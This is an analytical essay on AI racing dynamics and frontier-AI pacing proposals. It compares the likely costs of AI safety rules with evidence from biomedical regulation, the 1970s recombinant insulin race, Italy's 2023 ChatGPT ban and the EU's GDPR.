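*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarizes the model's main lesson, which is that each developer can have good reason to cut its own safety to win. Adding more teams generally makes the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, better information about how skilled everyone is generally does too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows it could win by cutting safety a little.

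The model supports Anthropic's argument that a close race with China would make companies and governments less careful. But it assumes that a single winner takes the whole prize, which is one of the points in dispute. It also assumes that each team chooses its level of safety only once, whereas a real company could become more cautious as the danger grew.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed.

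When more than a certain number of companies compete, they all keep racing even though the expected value of AGI to them is negative. A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources makes a catastrophe less likely below that number, because some of the extra money goes to safety, but more likely above it.

In the model, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors' best response is to slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. This casts doubt on the idea that rivals will race ahead when one company slows down. But Anthropic can abandon a voluntary 14-day wait whenever it likes, so its competitors may not find that commitment convincing.

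Results like these depend heavily on a model's assumptions. In an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), the danger appears as soon as there are two developers, but adding more competitors makes them less reckless. These models can explain why a company might cut corners, but they can't show how much safety real developers have given up or whether six weeks matters.

### Whether a lost lead is lost for good

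So far, developers have been able to recover from falling behind. Google trailed OpenAI after ChatGPT's release in 2022 and later caught up. Anthropic is concerned about China but rejects the idea of a "finish line" after which one country has won for good. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if a slowdown brought China close to overtaking it.

Alexander describes a Chinese strategy of staying one to two years behind in model quality while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. If China is following it, rules for hospitals and small businesses that use AI could slow the United States more in that race than safety tests at a few large developers would. Anthropic agrees that adoption matters but thinks model quality matters more.

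The argument that a developer could fall behind for good depends on what happens once AI can do all the work of AI research. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects that progress that now takes three to six months will then take a day at most, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. At that speed, a developer that reached this point six weeks after its rival would be 42 of those three-to-six-month steps behind. Nobody has seen this kind of research yet, and chip shortages or slow experiments could hold it back. But if Hammond is even partly right, past recoveries are a poor guide, and a lead of a few weeks could decide the race.

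People sometimes read too much into Aschenbrenner's comparison. He was writing about a lead of one to three years on superintelligence, and today's lead is probably less than one year. A delay of a few weeks could produce the advantage he describes only if something like Hammond's acceleration made those weeks equivalent to years.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." More than 1,200 people had signed it, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Amodei signed, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

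The letter calls for the ability to slow down later if AI research starts to run out of control, not for anyone to stop now. Dean Ball, who signed it, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's.

The signatories accept much of the argument that slowing one developer could decide the race, since they say that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they slowed down together. A shared rule solves the problem because it delays every company by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

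The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees that companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is already so great that a company should stop even if no other does, and that each company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. The Chicago model gives some support to the idea that others would find it easier to follow. Whether a company should stop alone depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the companies disagree about.

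A shared rule also needs a way to catch cheaters. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving customers and 25 percent on published safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for building better models. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that developers complied. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to build models that score below a certain perplexity until they understood their models better.

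Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a perplexity limit would help but that developers could get around it. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z, which would score badly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit.

Amodei favors regulating AI the way aviation is regulated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block unsafe ones. Such a law would deal with the careless American company by holding it to the same standard as everyone else.

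An American rule would not bind China. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down for about a year without being overtaken, and that China might choose to slow down as well. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China. If the talks failed and China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He agrees with the people who warn about China that a country that paused alone for a long time could lose its lead.

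Some outsiders doubt that the companies want to slow down. When Anthropic called for a worldwide pause mechanism in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Anthropic's later delay is some evidence against him, but weak evidence if it sets the company back only a few days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns at individual companies were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier."

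## How far the biomedical evidence carries over to AI

The biomedical evidence is a good guide to how compliance costs affect small AI developers, but it is of little help in estimating how much a long pause or a ban would harm the leading ones. Genetic engineering, chatbots and mobile apps are closer comparisons. In each case, the best-known account attributes more damage to a rule than the evidence supports.

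### Matching the rules

| Biomedical rule | Closest AI practice | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|
| An ethics board must approve a study before it starts | Testing a model before release | Partly. Both cause waiting, but most AI testing comes after the research |
| Every trial needs insurance, monitoring and paperwork | Complying with AI safety laws | Mostly. Both weigh most on small organizations, unless the law exempts them |
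| The government refuses to fund the work | Limits on public money or computing power | Poorly for money, since the leading developers have private funding. Limits on chips are closer to prohibition |
| The law forbids the work | A ban on a type of AI system | Yes in form, but the cost depends on whether anyone was ready to build the system |

Ethics review delays research, whereas testing an AI model before release mainly delays sales, because the developer can use the finished model internally and start on the next one during testing. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is closer to ethics review, because it delays research directly.

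The EU's AI Act mostly regulates products. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), the act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. A similar medical law would regulate drug sales but not clinical trials.

Limits on computing power are harder to get around than limits on funding. When the United States restricted federal money for stem cell research, laboratories could raise private money and buy the same equipment. A developer cut off from advanced chips has few other places to buy them, however much money it raises.

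The burden of a prohibition varies even more. Bans on pregnancies from edited embryos have imposed little burden so far because nobody could do the procedure safely. The AI Act's bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, took effect in February 2025, according to Fudan University, and they have presumably imposed little burden on most developers too. A ban on more capable general models would impose a far greater burden, because several companies are already spending billions of dollars to build them.

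### Four differences between AI and medicine

AI improves faster than most fields of medicine, so the same delay may set it back further. If the value of a field's output doubles every year, a six-week stop leaves that value about 8 percent lower at any later time than it would have been. At 5 percent growth a year, the loss is about 0.6 percent. But these figures assume that all progress stops for six weeks, while Anthropic's recent delay stopped only one training run. Faster progress also brings dangerous abilities sooner, which makes testing more valuable. Compounding is therefore a good argument against rules that stop research altogether, but a weak one against tests that run alongside it.

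Another difference is that only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models. A rule that applies to all of them affects nearly all frontier research, and no university or charity could take over the work. The American limits on stem cell funding affected so few papers that they could do little harm to the country's research overall, but a rule that slowed every leading AI developer by 2 percent would reduce the country's frontier AI research by about 2 percent.

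Concentration has advantages too. A regulator can more easily watch five developers than thousands of ethics boards. If a rule stops only one company, its rivals can serve its customers within days, so the country loses much less than the company does.

AI work is also easier to copy or move than a clinical trial, which needs patients and a hospital. A company can serve users from a data center in another country, and a competitor can learn from a model's answers. This suggests that substitution is stronger in AI. But the largest training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which a company can't move quickly. Moving also doesn't exempt a company from a law that applies based on where its customers are, as the AI Act does. Substitution is therefore probably strong when a rule blocks the use of an existing model, and weak when it stops several companies from training a better one.

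The benefits of safety rules also differ between biomedicine and AI. Ethics boards mainly protect study participants. Under US federal rules, these boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's results among its risks. A dangerous AI model could harm millions of people who never agreed to the risk, so preventing one disaster could justify a much greater burden on research than preventing one bad trial.

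The argument from wider harm has two weaknesses. First, nobody has measured how likely the largest harms are, and a big enough imagined disaster can justify almost any rule. Second, the protection depends on what rivals do. A hospital that cancels a dangerous trial protects its volunteers whatever other hospitals do, but a developer that withholds a dangerous model protects the public much less if a competitor releases a similar one. Shared rules are therefore more valuable in AI than in medicine, and rules for a single company are less valuable.

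### The race to make human insulin

AI safety rules resemble the safety rules for *recombinant DNA* (DNA joined from different sources) more closely than they resemble ethics review. Scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and make the public ill. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines that set how secure a laboratory had to be for each kind of experiment. The guidelines were mandatory for scientists with NIH funding and voluntary for private companies.

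People with diabetes then used insulin from pigs and cows, which was in limited supply and caused bad reactions in some patients. By 1977 Eli Lilly, the main American producer, had contracts with two teams looking for an alternative, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Three groups were soon trying to make bacteria produce human insulin. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, another was at the University of California, San Francisco, and the third was Genentech, a small start-up whose partners at the City of Hope medical center made DNA chemically.

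The rules burdened Gilbert's team heavily. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for about seven months, until February 1977. By the summer of 1978 the team had bacteria that made rat insulin. To use a gene copied from human tissue, the team needed a laboratory with the highest level of security, so in September 1978 it worked at Porton Down, a British military research site. But rat DNA had contaminated the team's material, and the experiment failed.

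Genentech's partners built the insulin genes from chemicals, without using human tissue. The strictest requirements did not apply to synthetic genes, so the work could go ahead in California. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* dates Genentech's success to August 1978.

Genentech had therefore won before Gilbert's team began its experiment in England, so the failure there did not decide the race. Harvard would have had to start on the human gene months earlier to win, and it might have done so without the moratorium and the search for a secure laboratory. But its first attempt failed because of contamination, which could have happened at Harvard too, although mistakes may have been more likely in an unfamiliar laboratory.

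Genentech also had advantages that had nothing to do with the rules. Its partners had a new, fast way to make DNA and had already used synthetic DNA to produce a smaller hormone in 1977. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) explains the company's commercial success by comparing its goals with those of the university departments, and argues against histories that treat all the teams as competing for the same goal. The rules clearly handicapped Harvard, but the evidence doesn't show that Harvard would have beaten Genentech without them.

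The San Francisco team probably lost less time. In March 1977 the team learned that it had broken the guidelines, apparently by mistake, when it put the rat insulin gene into a carrier that NIH had not fully approved. It destroyed the results, repeated the work with an approved carrier and published it that June. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the speed of the insulin research and the shortcuts scientists might have taken had raised doubts. The likely rewards included lucrative contracts and a Nobel Prize.

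The United States lost little or nothing, because Genentech, which won the race, was also American. Eli Lilly developed the company's insulin into the first commercial health product made with recombinant DNA, according to *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983). NIH loosened its guidelines in a major revision in December 1978, only three months after Gilbert's team went to England.

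An AI rule that covered one way of building a model but not another could have a similar effect. It might change which company leads without slowing the country. Whether that would be bad depends on which method is safer. Synthetic insulin genes avoided one danger that had prompted the strict rules, the chance that DNA from human tissue might carry an unknown virus.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after addressing those concerns. The sudden ban let researchers compare Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries, using public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

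The best-known result on Italy's ChatGPT ban was published within three weeks of the ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered. They measured output by releases of finished versions of programs, which are rare. Among users who listed an employer, the chance of a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for users without a listed employer.

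The same researchers later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared the four working days before the ban began with the four after. They found no significant overall effect on whether programmers produced anything on a given day. During the ban, experienced programmers solved fewer reported problems. Less experienced ones became about 8 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they didn't recognize.

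Four days may be too short to see the effect on software projects. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 percent during the ban relative to that of programmers in the other two countries, then returned to normal. They also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages, though that result is less certain.

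The 6.4 percent figure depends partly on the choice of starting date. In the paper's weekly estimates, Italian output relative to the other countries was somewhat higher in the first month of the study than in the second. A rough calculation from those estimates puts the fall at about 4 percent if only the last four weeks before the ban are used for comparison. The difference between the two months could be due to chance, but it makes the size of the loss less certain.

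Many Italians may also have avoided the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. If many programmers used a VPN, the measured loss is smaller than the loss from a ban that nobody could evade. Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether programmers switched to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that remained available, and found no sign that they had.

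Even a 6.4 percent drop in output for four weeks amounts to about half a percent of a year's work. The case is weak evidence of how testing a model before release affects output, because Italy took away a tool that people were already using. It is also dated, because the chatbot of 2023 mostly answered questions and wrote short pieces of code, while current models can do much larger programming jobs. Losing them would presumably reduce output far more.

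### EU privacy law and new apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, restricted what companies could do with personal data and obliged app developers to protect it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law had caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by 47.2 percent.

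The apps that disappeared had accounted for only about 3 percent of use, so the fall in new apps mattered more. Use of the apps launched after the law was 45.3 percent lower relative to the size of the market, nearly the same as the fall in the number of new apps. This suggests that the missing apps would have been about as popular as the ones that appeared. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, a costly rule would mostly have discouraged the failures, and use would have fallen less than the number of apps. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the value of apps to consumers would fall by about a third in the long run.

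The study has no control group, though Janßen and colleagues looked for one among developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7 to 50 percent in the other countries. They took the similar rates as a sign that the law affected apps worldwide, since it covers any app with European users, but the rates would also be similar if something else had removed apps everywhere.

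Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, proposed that the other cause was Google's removal of outdated apps from its store, which followed its December 2017 announcement that apps would have to meet newer technical standards. The full reply, from the University of Oxford (2022), adds that a sharp fall began in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, with 116,654 apps vanishing in one day. Apple's store had no similar drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps after the law, but it had already been losing apps at a comparable rate.

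This objection is convincing about the apps that disappeared, but less so about the missing new ones. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. The decline had begun on both platforms in 2017. Janßen and colleagues think developers were preparing for the law, though a maturing market would produce the same pattern. Their survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence that the law mattered. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed.

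Kesler's later research on Apple had the same problem. PPC Land reports that about 44 percent of the apps in that study left Apple's store within four years of a new privacy policy, but the largest drop came while Apple itself was removing inactive apps. The number of apps that disappear is weak evidence of a law's effect when the store's operator is also deleting apps.

The finding about new apps matters more for AI developers than the finding about old ones, because many small companies build products on top of the leading models and nobody can reliably predict which will succeed. A compliance cost that the largest developers hardly notice could stop some of those products from being built, as European trial rules seem to have prevented some academic trials.

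### Newer evidence on AI rules

Privacy law also changed who invested in European companies. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarizes a study of 97,717 investments from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent relative to deals in the United States, though the decline eased over time. Deals by EU investors did not fall significantly. The 21 percent figure overstates the European loss if some investors moved their money to American companies.

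The broadest recent study, *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), finds much less damage. It uses 4.7 million European patent applications to examine GDPR, the EU's climate program and the AI Act. Patenting in the EU did not fall in absolute terms after any of them, and in AI the EU did better than the United States. EU privacy patents fell relative to those in other countries, but the number of high-quality ones rose. The study attributes only about 2 percent of the EU-US gap in research spending to stricter regulation.

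These results suggest there was no collapse, but there could still have been a smaller loss. Patents in a booming field can keep rising even if a law slows their growth. The EU also paired the AI Act with large subsidies, which could have hidden any harm. Most of the act's duties began in 2025 or later, too recently to have much effect on patent data released in February 2026. The 2 percent figure also counts regulation separately from causes such as Europe's shallower capital markets, although the investment study suggests that regulation can affect the supply of capital.

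In a survey described in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 percent said they had not. The survey can't show how valuable those features were or whether some of them should have been removed.

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the act could weaken American companies' lead over China because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe and so bear most of the burden. The burden is real, but the act applies equally to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. An American company that found compliance too expensive could also leave the European market and keep developing its models at home. It would lose sales that help pay for research, so the harm to its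 lead would depend on how much of its revenue comes from Europe.
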